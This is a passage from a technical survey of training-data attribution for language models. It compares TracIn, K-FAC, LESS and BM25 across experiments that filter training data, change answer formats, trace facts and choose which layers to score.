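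He then scored individual responses using a pair of sentences that differed only in the planted word. After adjusting for fluency, he measured how often a response with the planted word ranked above one without it, where chance is 0.5. Three runs gave 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, compared with 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74 for gradient length alone. The 0.62 fell to 0.53 on a new set of responses from the same model.

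## Experiments that control what the training data contains

Planted errors are more uniform than most training text. To test attribution on ordinary text, researchers can remove sentences from the training data instead of altering them. They train one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that have some property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the first model can use the construction correctly, it probably learned the construction from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should rank them above sentences that merely look like the query.

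This design needs a property that a filter can find reliably and that the model learns from the sentences the filter finds, not from combinations of other text. Sindlinger and colleagues chose grammatical constructions and facts that seemed likely to meet both conditions, although neither holds perfectly.

### Training with and without the evidence

They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed English text. They tested four grammatical phenomena with pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect:

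- existential "there": "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars"
- reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself"
- polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore"
- wh-islands, which limit where a question word can go: "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"

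A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. The benchmark for facts contains 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For these, the model must rank the right answer above every alternative in three differently worded sentences. The general corpus contained little about most of these facts, so the researchers also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For both corpora, they kept only the facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences.

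To filter out a fact, they removed every sentence that mentions both of its entities. They also removed sentences that mention only one, unless that entity was very common. The table gives the results for the largest models.

| Property | Test items | Full model correct (%) | Filtered model correct (%) | Items only the full model got right | Items only the filtered model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
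| Existential "there" | 1,000 | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 1 |
| Polarity items | 100 | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 1 |
| Wh-islands | 1,000 | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 49 |
| Reflexives | 1,000 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 103 |
| Facts, general corpus | 601 | 18.8 | 15.1 | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5 | 17.3 | 261 | 158 |

The items that only the full model got right became the queries for the attribution test. For existential "there" and polarity items, nearly every change between the two models was in the expected direction. For facts, the filtered model lost 52 correct answers on the general corpus but gained 30. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to competition between answers. For instance, with fewer sentences about Warsaw in the training data, the model is less likely to rank Warsaw above Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

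Some answers may also have changed by chance, because the two models saw their data in different orders and each experiment used a single seed. If random variation changes answers equally often in both directions, as many as 30 of the 52 facts might have changed without any filtering. Queries about those facts would have no special connection to the filtered sentences, so even a perfect attribution method could score badly on them.

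### What the methods retrieved

Sindlinger and colleagues ranked a sample of five million training sentences for each grammatical query by the contrastive score of the correct sentence against the incorrect one. They compared K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity, the cosine between gradients with no correction for curvature. The table gives precision at 10 for the largest model, as a percentage.

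| Phenomenon | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Wh-islands | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

For facts, precision was at most 35% on the general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia, with TrackStar best and K-FAC close behind. K-FAC was best for all four phenomena, which suggests that correcting for curvature helps, although the figures for polarity items come from only 33 queries.

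BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, did about as well as K-FAC on wh-islands, and did worse than the best gradient method on everything else. The perfect score on reflexives means little, because subtracting the score for "The boy hurt herself" from the score for "The boy hurt himself" leaves only a search for "himself", and the researchers had identified the reflexive sentences by searching for such words. On facts, the subtraction harms BM25. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only "France", so any sentence about France scores well. BM25 found many more of the relevant sentences when it searched with the correct statement alone.

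For the gradient methods, how much the contrast helped depended on the property. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for existential "there", wh-islands and facts. For reflexives and polarity items, the contrast worked much better than either sentence alone. The incorrect sentence was always less informative than the correct one, probably because it is only one of many possible mistakes. Someone who has no corrected output can't tell in advance which kind of case they have, so the success of a plain ranking on one construction is weak evidence that it will work on another.

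The correct retrievals also mostly repeated the specific word in the query. When K-FAC returned a sentence with a reflexive, it was the same reflexive as in the query 96% of the time. For polarity items, the figure was 79%. The methods therefore found more evidence about particular words than about a general rule.

Most of the other sentences in K-FAC's top ten for grammar had part of the construction. A query about "himself" might return a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee", where the pronoun also has to match "the boy". Queries about polarity items returned sentences with a negation but no polarity item, or the reverse. A few of these apparent misses may have been correct, because the filters missed some sentences. In a check by hand, they caught 78% of the existential sentences and 62% of the wh-island sentences.

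For facts, the top ten were more mixed. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19% of the retrieved sentences mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned only one. Some expressed the right relation for the wrong entity, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany for a query about the capital of France. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% and partly overlapped with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on dividing gradients by their norm, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

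The precision figures for facts count every sentence that mentions only one of the entities as a miss. The filter also removed many of these sentences. Removing them may have contributed to the filtered model not knowing the fact, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

### Retraining without the look-alikes

Pronouns and negations are common in any text, so finding them in a top ten means little without knowing how often they occur in random sentences. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared top-ranked sentences with random ones for 15 grammatical phenomena and also tested whether the look-alikes matter. They use "indirect evidence" to mean sentences that lack a construction but help a model learn it.

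They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, varying only the initial parameters. Their query measures how strongly a model prefers grammatical sentences. For one pair, let m be the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The loss is

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and its gradient is

−σ(−m) ∇m

This is the contrastive gradient weighted by σ(−m), which falls as the model's confidence rises. The weight is 0.5 for a pair with m = 0 and about 0.05 for a pair with m = 3, so pairs where the model's preference is weak count more in the query.

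Dai and colleagues ranked all the training sentences with EK-FAC, dropped those flagged by hand-written rules as containing the construction, and took the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained the model without these sentences, keeping the initial parameters and the order of the remaining data the same. For comparison, they also retrained without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency.

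Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the random sentences did, for every phenomenon and every model. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores had less effect, so word overlap doesn't explain the result. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3, so the sentences weren't just good training data in general.

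One test construction is a reflexive that refers to a subject containing a relative clause. The indirect evidence for it included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive but no relative clause. In the 11 phenomena where the rate could be measured, the indirect evidence met the filter's structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as the random sentences did. Its word overlap with the queries was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random sentences.

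These rankings had low precision. Sentences with the construction made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential, and never more than 34.1%. This is partly because most of the constructions are rare. Only five of the 15 had at least 60,000 examples in the corpus, and a construction with 6,000 examples couldn't fill more than a tenth of the list. But the retraining results show that the rest of the list was not just noise.

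For the five common constructions, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that did contain the construction, and accuracy fell less than when they removed the indirect evidence. But they chose the indirect sentences for their high influence and the direct ones at random, and many other direct examples remained in the training data, so this result does not show that indirect evidence matters more.

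The largest drops were generally for constructions that the models had barely learned, including one on which they scored 31%, well below chance. In those cases, removing the sentences may have changed the models' biases about the test's sentence templates more than what they had learned about the grammar. The rules may also have missed some sentences with the construction, since nobody checked a sample of the indirect evidence by hand. Because the researchers removed the sentences as a group, the experiment doesn't show which sentences mattered.

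### Answer format and what LESS selects

Fine-tuning examples can resemble each other in the form of their answers. Questions that test factual knowledge are often multiple-choice, for instance, so if two of them have similar gradients, we can't tell whether the shared knowledge or the shared format is the cause. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two by rewriting the same questions in different formats.

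The researchers took five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and code, and converted each into seven answer formats. Two of the formats ask for a judgement (True/False or Yes/No), four are multiple-choice with different labels, and one asks for JSON, a structured data format. They could then compare the resulting 35 data sets while holding either the questions or the format fixed.

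For 64 examples from each data set, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer and averaged the cosine over all pairs of examples from two different sets. They left out the parameters that represent individual words, so that shared answer words couldn't raise the similarity directly. Variation among the examples in a set lowers the average, so they corrected for it:

alignment of A and B = (average cosine between A and B) / √(average cosine within A × average cosine within B)

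If the average cosine is 0.25 within A, 0.16 within B and 0.08 between them, the alignment is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

Alignment was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same class of format, but about 0 between versions of the same benchmark in two different classes of format. The second figure was no higher than for data sets that shared neither questions nor format. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in eight models from four families, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. It was already present at the earliest pretraining checkpoints and persisted after instruction tuning.

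These results are relevant to *LESS*, which selects fine-tuning data by the cosine between gradients. Its developers wrote that it goes beyond surface form and finds examples of the necessary reasoning skills. Kim and colleagues analysed the developers' released selections, which contain 13,533 examples for each target from a pool of 270,000. The table shows how common the target's answer format was in each selection, relative to its share of the pool.

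| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Frequency in the selection relative to the pool |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | A letter | 3.7 times |
| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | Step-by-step reasoning | 2.4 times |
| TydiQA, questions in several languages | A short answer | 1.9 times |

The pool contained no data from any of the three benchmarks, and the pattern was the same for all three released seeds.

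Selecting for format can be useful. Suppose that a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter half the time, and that when it does, it chooses the correct letter, B, 40% of the time. The probability of B is 0.2, and the loss splits into two parts:

−ln 0.2 = −ln 0.5 − ln 0.4 = 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61

A training example on any subject can remove up to 0.69 of this loss by teaching the model to answer with a letter. Kim and colleagues qualify their own results similarly, noting that data in the right format often raises benchmark scores. They dispute the claim that similar gradients indicate shared skills, but not the gains measured in *LESS*.

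Other researchers have not always found such gains. Jiao and colleagues used *LESS* to select data for an 8-billion-parameter model from a different pool. The model scored 60.0 on MMLU, 59.5 on school mathematics and 64.2 on BBH, while models trained on random selections averaged 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6. A method based on the model's internal activations did slightly better than random selection on two of the three benchmarks.

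Learning the format can't fully explain the alignment that Kim and colleagues measured. An instruction-tuned model should nearly always answer with a letter when asked for one, so the format part of its loss should be close to zero. Yet formats still dominated the gradients of such models. One possible reason is that cosine similarity doesn't depend on a gradient's size, so a component common to all letter answers can dominate the gradient's direction even when the gradient is tiny.

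Averages over whole data sets also hide differences between individual examples. If every example in a pool had the same answer format, format could no longer affect the ranking, and the ranking might depend on content instead. Kim and colleagues suggest testing this by converting a pool to a single format before selecting from it.

### Tracing facts to known sentences

Researchers can also control the data by labelling which sentences state a fact. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences already annotated with the facts they express. They blanked out one entity in each sentence and fine-tuned mT5, a fairly small language model, to fill in the blanks. They then used the facts it learned during fine-tuning as queries. They also built an artificial version with 50,000 invented facts about numbered entities. Each entity had several names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV",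 which reduced the word overlap between queries and evidence.

For each query, the methods ranked only part of the training set: the correct sentences, the top 100 sentences from BM25, 100 random sentences with the same answer and 100 other random sentences. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| Similarity of internal activations | 64.3 | 99.6 |
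| TracIn | 48.6 | 100.0 |
| Any sentence with the same answer | 14.5 | 36.5 |

TracIn was the worst of the three serious methods on real facts and the best on invented ones. Word overlap gave BM25 an advantage on the real facts, but some of the labels may also have been wrong. mT5 was trained on Wikipedia during pretraining, so it may have nearly learned many of the facts before fine-tuning began. A sentence stating such a fact would then have contributed little, and a low score for it would be correct. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. TracIn's score on the real facts rose to 62.4 when they used gradients from pretraining checkpoints, where the model still had more to learn.

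They also noticed that the attribution methods tended to return sentences with the same answer as the query, so they included 100 such sentences among the candidates. *FASTTRACK* reported the same tendency in TracIn two years later, and found that TracIn missed supporting sentences when the training question was constructed differently from the query. BM25 also depended on wording, and its precision and recall dropped sharply when the researchers paraphrased the queries.

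Jiao and colleagues showed how much the ranking of methods depends on the test. In earlier versions of the fact-tracing task, BM25 and similarity of activations often beat the gradient methods. In their version, planted false facts break the word overlap that BM25 relies on, and the cosine between gradients did better than BM25. On two models with 1 billion parameters, the gradient cosine put 49% and 58% of the relevant examples in the top 50, compared with 31% and 24% for BM25. Similarity of activations reached 38% and 55%, and it matched the gradient cosine on an 8-billion-parameter model.

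In the benchmark's harder test for unsafe examples, many of the 100 examples that the attribution methods ranked as most unsafe were safe answers to harmful requests. No method was best on every task in the benchmark.

### Error or unexpected cause?

Suppose a method traces a model's output about the capital of France to a training sentence about the capital of Germany. The attribution may be wrong, and removing the sentence would not change the output. Or the sentence may have helped teach the model to complete "The capital of", which makes it a real cause even though most people would not consider it relevant. Dai and colleagues note that these cases are hard to tell apart without an independent theory of which training data should matter. They suggest testing attribution on grammar because linguistics has such theories.

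An experiment by Yu and colleagues gives clear evidence that some look-alikes are errors. They trained a model on invented rules for sorting objects, such as sending stalled vehicles to a queue named after a tree. With the usual loss, the names of the objects got the highest scores, and one document that stated the right rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds loss, which doesn't shrink the gradient of words the model predicts confidently, the words for the outcome scored highest and that document rose to 12th.

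They then tested the switch to log-odds by retraining a model on the real facts from Akyürek and colleagues. At the largest number of removals tested, deleting TRAK's highest-ranked documents lowered accuracy by 8% with the usual scores and by 40% with log-odds. For EK-FAC, using log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring words in each document increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Some documents that the usual scores ranked lower therefore mattered more than the highest-ranked ones, though the highest-ranked ones may still have had some effect.

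Comparing methods with each other can't settle whether they find the examples that influenced a model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods were based on gradients, internal activations, separate text-embedding models or word overlap. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately well on how to rank the training data, but methods of different kinds agreed little, so gradient scores are not just a compute-heavy measure of how similar two texts are. Schoenegger and Roth traced the agreement between different kinds of method to a mixture of prompt wording, shared words and similarities in task structure. Two methods can therefore agree on an example for superficial reasons, and their agreement is weak evidence that the example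 influenced the model.

The choice of query also affects which reading is more plausible. In the multiple-choice example, a training example that only teaches the model to answer with a letter really does lower the loss on B. Suppose we compare B with another letter, C, which the model chooses 30% of the time when it answers with a letter. The difference between the two losses is

−ln(0.5 × 0.4) + ln(0.5 × 0.3) = ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.29

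The 0.5 cancels, so an example that only makes letters more likely has a contrastive score of zero. If such an example ranks highly for a contrastive query, the ranking is probably wrong. If it ranks highly for a plain query, the ranking may correctly reflect an effect that nobody meant to measure.

The partial matches that Sindlinger and colleagues found could be real causes or side effects of the method. The contrast should have cancelled most of what the two sentences of a pair share, and the results of Dai and colleagues make it plausible that many of the matches were real causes. The verbless fragments look more like a side effect of dividing by gradient length. Testing this would require retraining without each group of sentences and comparing the results with random removal. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models for their retraining tests, and their whole validation took about 5,700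 GPU-hours, for networks roughly half the size of GPT-2 small.

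## Shared parameters: cancellation, layer choice and looped models

A training example can get a high score for an unrelated query because the two use the same parameters. Almost every example uses a network's last layer and its biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. A language model also applies each layer's weights at every token position, and a looped transformer applies one block of layers several times in a row. The gradient for these shared weights is therefore a sum of many separate contributions, which may partly cancel.

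### Cancellation between training examples

Suppose eight training examples use a bias, and its gradient is 1 for four of them and −1 for the other four. One pass through the data leaves the bias about where it started. But if the query's gradient for the bias is 3, then, ignoring the learning rate, TracIn adds 3 to the scores of the first four examples and subtracts 3 from the scores of the other four. The bias therefore moves every example up or down the ranking, even though training hardly changed it.

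Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, call this cancellation. They measure it for a group of parameters W with a ratio:

C(W) = [sum over checkpoints i and examples z of ηᵢ ‖∇L(z, θᵢ)‖] / [sum over checkpoints i of ‖Wᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢ‖]

Here the gradients cover only the parameters in W. The numerator adds up the lengths of the individual examples' updates, and the denominator is the distance W actually moved. If five examples have a gradient of 1 and three have −1, the lengths add up to 8η and the bias moves by 2η, so the ratio is 4. The ratio also depends on the batch size and on how far apart the checkpoints are, so only comparisons within one training run mean much.

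Yeh and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to sort news articles into four topics. Excluding word embeddings, it had 21,222 parameters, 102 of which were biases. The cancellation ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. The two groups had similar summed gradient lengths, but the biases moved a distance of only 0.74, compared with 4.37 for the weights.

They then tested whether the biases harm the scores. For each test article, they removed the top-ranked proponents of its correct topic from the training data, retrained the network and measured the change in that topic's probability, which should fall. They did the same for opponents, whose removal should raise it. The average changes were −0.036 for proponents and +0.011 for opponents with the biases included, and −0.065 and +0.046 without them. (The paper's text swaps the labels of the two measures, but its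 table has them right.) Leaving out the biases, which are 102 parameters, therefore made the scores clearly better at finding training examples that affect the prediction.

These scores are accurate for single steps, since a step on an example with a bias gradient of 1 does move the bias. But nearly every example has a gradient on a bias, so the loss usually curves sharply along it, and later training undoes most of an earlier step's effect. Influence functions correct for this in principle through the inverse Hessian, but TracIn does not.

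Yeh and colleagues expected more cancellation in later layers, because different examples use those layers in similar ways. In their network, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. The table shows TracIn's results with each layer's weights.

| Parameters in the score | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
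|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings (first layer) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The two early layers have lower ratios and better scores. But a comparison of four layers in one network isn't enough to separate the effect of cancellation from that of everything else that changes with depth. The word embeddings also scored only slightly better than all layers together.

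The last layer has another weakness. Its gradient is the product of the output gradient δ and the layer's input a, so a training example's score is (δ · δ′)(a · a′), where δ′ and a′ belong to the query. If a and a′ are similar for most pairs of texts, the ranking depends mainly on how badly the model fits each training example, whatever the query is. On a task of recognising toxic comments, an average of 49 of the top 100 examples for a query were also in the top 100 by output gradient alone, while 22 were in the top 100 by similarity of a. One comment was the top proponent for one query and was among the top 20 proponents or top 20 opponents for 39 of 40 queries. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the last layer's inputs keep too little detail about a sentence, which would harm the scores even without cancellation.

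### TracIn on word embeddings

A language model's first layer stores a vector for each word in its vocabulary, called the word's embedding. In BERT-base, an older model that people mostly fine-tune for classification, the embeddings take up 23 million parameters. A text has a non-zero gradient only for the embeddings of its own words, so the TracIn score on this layer is a short sum:

score(z, q) = sum over the words w that occur in both z and q of ∇_w L(z) · ∇_w L(q)

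where ∇_w is the gradient for the embedding of w. Yeh and colleagues call this method TracIn-WE. A faster version keeps only the ten positions in each text with the largest gradients.

The formula resembles the word matching in BM25, but the gradient depends on context because it reaches an embedding through all the layers above it. Yeh and colleagues show this with the word "not" in a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another. The contribution of "not" was 0.34 between an example with "I do not like him" and one with "I do not like to read". It was −0.05 when the second example instead used "not only", which isn't a negation.

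Two texts with no words in common can still get a nonzero score, since the model adds the same start and end markers to every text. The sum also shows which words contribute most to the score. For one pair of comments, the word "lazy" contributed −7.6 of the total −9.2.

For the main test, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models and removed between 10 and 100 of 50,000 training examples for each query, retraining ten times for each number removed. For the sentence-pair task, they used a larger training set and removed up to 5,000 examples. Each cell in the table gives the average change in the correct label's probability, first for removing proponents and then for removing opponents. The word-overlap baseline replaces the similarity of the last layer's inputs with a standard measure of shared words.

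| Task and model | Last layer | Word overlap | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, small BERT | −0.013, +0.023 | −0.067, +0.063 | −0.100, +0.149 |
| News topics, small BERT | −0.021, +0.028 | −0.090, +0.072 | −0.166, +0.130 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT-base | +0.006, +0.026 | −0.004, +0.005 | −0.198, +0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | +0.001, +0.003 | −0.001, +0.006 | −0.030, +0.033 |

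TracIn-WE beat TracIn on the last layer in every comparison. It also beat word overlap, so it does more than match words. The RoBERTa result is weaker evidence because its standard errors are about 0.015 to 0.02. An influence function restricted to the last layer did about as badly as TracIn on that layer, so correcting for curvature within the layer didn't fix the problem.

Another experiment was an attempt to correct 40 of the toxicity classifier's mistakes. Removing 50 opponents chosen by TracIn-WE and retraining corrected a mistake 73% of the time, compared with 33% for the last-layer influence function. Because these were borderline cases, retraining without removing anything corrected a mistake 30% of the time, so using the last-layer scores improved the rate by only 3 percentage points.

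TracIn-WE depends heavily on shared words. Yeh and colleagues restricted the ranking to the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap with the query. When the embeddings could change during training, removing examples from this group had no useful effect, whichever method chose them. When the embeddings were frozen, TracIn-WE did better than the other methods, but the changes were only −0.018 and +0.026. A method that finds influence mainly through shared words will tend to miss influence that works in other ways, though training examples may mostly affect these classifiers through particular words. Yeh and colleagues tested only classifiers, and say that their findings about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text.

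Many models that generate text, including GPT-2, also use one matrix for two purposes. The matrix turns each input word into a vector, and the model uses it again at the end to compute a score for every possible next word. The gradient for this matrix is the sum of an input part and an output part:

∇L = ∇L(input) + ∇L(output)

The input part of the gradient is zero for tokens that are not in the text, but the output part is normally nonzero for every token, because training lowers the probability of every token that did not come next. GPT-2's matrix has 50,257 rows, one for each token in its vocabulary. A text of 100 tokens changes at most 100 rows through the input part and normally all of them through the output part.

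When a model uses the same matrix for its first and last layers, the score on that matrix is no longer a short sum over shared words, and there is no separate first layer to choose. We can split each gradient into its input and output parts and use only the product of the input parts. This restores the word-by-word sum but leaves out real effects, because a training step that changes a word's row as an output also changes how the model represents the word as an input. The BERT classifiers have a separate output layer, so this problem didn't arise in the deletion tests.

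### Does cancellation show which layers to use?

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the idea on larger models. They flipped 20% of the training labels in eight language-understanding tasks, then fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on them. They scored each training example for its effect on up to 500 validation examples, removed the 30% with the lowest scores and fine-tuned again. They computed separate scores from the word embeddings, each quarter of the attention layers and the classification head (the last layer), and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

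The embeddings again had the lowest cancellation ratios, at 2.2 to 3.5 in the three models for which the paper gives them, compared with 3.1 to 20.5 for the other groups. But the ratio poorly predicted the model's accuracy after filtering. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.4 to 0.3 across methods and models, and was mostly close to zero for Llama and Mistral. It should have been strongly negative if cancellation made the scores less accurate.

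One reason is that a ratio for a whole group can hide cancellation in individual parameters. Suppose two examples have gradients of (1, 10) and (−1, 10). Their gradients for the first parameter cancel completely. But each gradient has a length of about 10.05 and their sum has a length of 20, so the ratio for the pair is 1.005, which suggests no cancellation. Vitel and Chhabra found embedding parameters with infinite ratios in a layer where the median ratio was 1.

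They also prove that adding a parameter with extreme cancellation can make a noisy example easier to tell from a clean one. With two parameters, for instance, the mislabelled example might have the gradient (−1, −4) and the clean one (0.5, 4), so their gradients for the second parameter cancel completely. The table gives the dot products for two possible validation examples.

| Validation gradient | Mislabelled, first parameter only | Clean, first parameter only | Mislabelled, both parameters | Clean, both parameters |
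|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0.5 | −5 | 4.5 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0.5 | 3 | −3.5 |

In the first row, the second parameter widens the gap between the examples from 1.5 to 9.5, because a wrong label and a right one should push a parameter in opposite directions, which is what cancellation means. In the second row the gap also widens, to 6.5, but the mislabelled example now has the higher score. The theorem covers only the absolute size of the gap, and it proves only that a suitable validation example exists. It therefore refutes the claim that high-cancellation parameters always do harm, but it doesn't show that they usually help.

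The next table shows which layers worked best for TracIn. The win rate is how often filtering with one layer's scores gave higher accuracy than filtering with another's on the same task with the same seed.

| Layers in the score | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| First quarter of attention layers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
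| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

On the three larger models, early or middle attention layers did better than the embeddings. The other two methods, DataInf and the cosine between gradients, gave mostly similar results, though on RoBERTa-Large they did best with later attention layers. But the embeddings beat the classification head on every model, so in this comparison the first layer is better than the last, despite the paper's title.

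On Llama, the choice of layer made little difference. The best configuration had a win rate of 0.65 against all the others, while removing a random 30% of the data gave 0.64. Many mislabelled examples were at the top of the influence ranking as well as at the bottom, so removing the bottom 30% missed those at the top. Removing all the mislabelled examples and a tenth of the clean ones gave a win rate of 0.97, so better influence scores could have improved the result considerably.

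### Averaging or voting

Vitel and Chhabra's results also depend on how they combine the scores for different layers and validation examples. The usual method is to average them, which lets a few very large scores decide the ranking. An alternative is voting. For each validation example and layer, the training example with the lowest score gets k votes, the next lowest gets k − 1, and so on down to zero. The training examples with the most votes are removed first.

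Suppose training example A scores −1 for each of three validation examples, B scores −9, 2 and 2, and C scores 3, 1 and 1. The averages are −1, −1.67 and 1.67, so averaging removes B first, although B helps with two of the three validation examples. With k = 2, A gets five votes and B and C get two each, so voting removes A, which slightly harms performance on all three.

The effect on Mistral was large. The table gives the accuracy after filtering with TracIn, averaged over the eight tasks.

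| Layers in the score | Averaging | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| First quarter of attention layers | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| All layers | 70.2 | 78.3 |

Removing examples at random gave an accuracy of 73.6, and removing every mislabelled example gave 81.9. The choice of layer changes the accuracy by five points with averaging but by one point with voting, and with voting the classification head does as well as the embeddings.

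The averages for all layers and for the classification head alone are the same, and nearly the same on Llama, probably because the head's scores are large enough to outweigh the others. So when a layer looks bad, much of the problem may be scale. Voting made the cosine's results worse on Mistral, which fits this explanation because the cosine has no scale to correct. But voting, unlike averaging, also ignores validation examples that the model gets wrong, so some of the gain may come from that.

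Yeh and colleagues look for the few training examples that changed the model's answer to one query, while Vitel and Chhabra look for the 30% of the data that is worst for a whole validation set. An example that misleads the model about one comment may be useful for hundreds of others, so a layer could do well on one test and badly on the other. Yeh and colleagues' deletion test is more relevant to tracing a particular output, but it covers smaller models.

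Vitel and Chhabra also froze the word embeddings during fine-tuning and computed gradients for them only to score the data. No training example could have affected the model by changing an embedding, so the embedding scores measure a kind of similarity, not influence that passed through the embeddings. This puts the embeddings at a disadvantage compared with the earlier tests, in which they could change.

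### One layer, many token positions

A language model applies the same weights to every token in a text. If the text has n tokens, a linear layer's gradient is the sum of one product for each position:

∇L = δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + … + δₙaₙᵀ

The dot product between a training example and a query is then a sum over pairs of positions:

∇L(z) · ∇L(q) = sum over positions j in z and k in q of (δⱼ · δ′ₖ)(aⱼ · a′ₖ)

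A pair contributes a lot if the layer gets similar inputs at the two positions and similar changes to its output would lower both losses. A 100-token training text and a 20-token query give 2,000 pairs. Large positive and negative terms can cancel, so the total can be near zero even when a few words have a strong effect. One way to avoid this is to score a document by its ten highest-scoring words, as Yu and colleagues did with invented facts.

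Weight sharing also complicates the curvature. K-FAC approximates the average product of the gradient with itself. With n positions, this product has n² terms:

G = average of the sum over positions j and k of (aⱼaₖᵀ) ⊗ (δⱼδₖᵀ)

The usual version for transformers, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses, treats tokens as separate examples. It keeps the n terms in which j and k are the same position and drops the rest. Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, call this version "expand". Their alternative, "reduce", averages the inputs over positions and sums the output gradients before K-FAC multiplies them. They prove that, for networks made only of linear layers, expand is exact when every position has its own prediction, and reduce is exact when the network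 combines the positions into one prediction.

The table shows the difference for a layer with one input, one output and two token positions. The variable s is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Inputs | Output gradients | True curvature | Expand | Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | s, s | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 1 | s, −s | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | two independent signs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, −1 | s, −s | 4 | 2 | 0 |

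Expand is correct only when the positions are unrelated. In the second row, the contributions from the two positions cancel in every example, so the weight has no curvature, but expand still assigns it as much curvature as before. An influence function using this estimate would shrink or enlarge the wrong directions.

Dropping the mixed terms causes no error in a language model's last layer, because K-FAC samples its target words independently at each position and the mixed terms average to zero. In earlier layers they don't, because attention lets each token affect the predictions at all later positions, so the output gradients at two positions both depend on the same later words. EK-FAC still takes its directions from K-FAC, but it can correct the sizes if it measures the squared gradient of the whole text rather than of each token. In this one-weight example, it would then give the true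 curvature in every row.

### One block, many loops

A standard transformer passes its input through a stack of layers with different parameters. A looped transformer has one block of layers and applies it again and again, so it can do more computation on a hard problem without more parameters or a longer answer. If h₀ is the internal representation of the input and F is the block, then

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, θ) for t = 1, 2, …, T

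TracIn gives one score for the block, which doesn't show at which loop a training example matters. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, split the score up by loop. To see how, imagine that each loop has its own copy of the block's parameters, all with the same values. Let φₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the copy at loop t. A change in the real parameters changes every copy at once, so by the chain rule

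∇L = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_T

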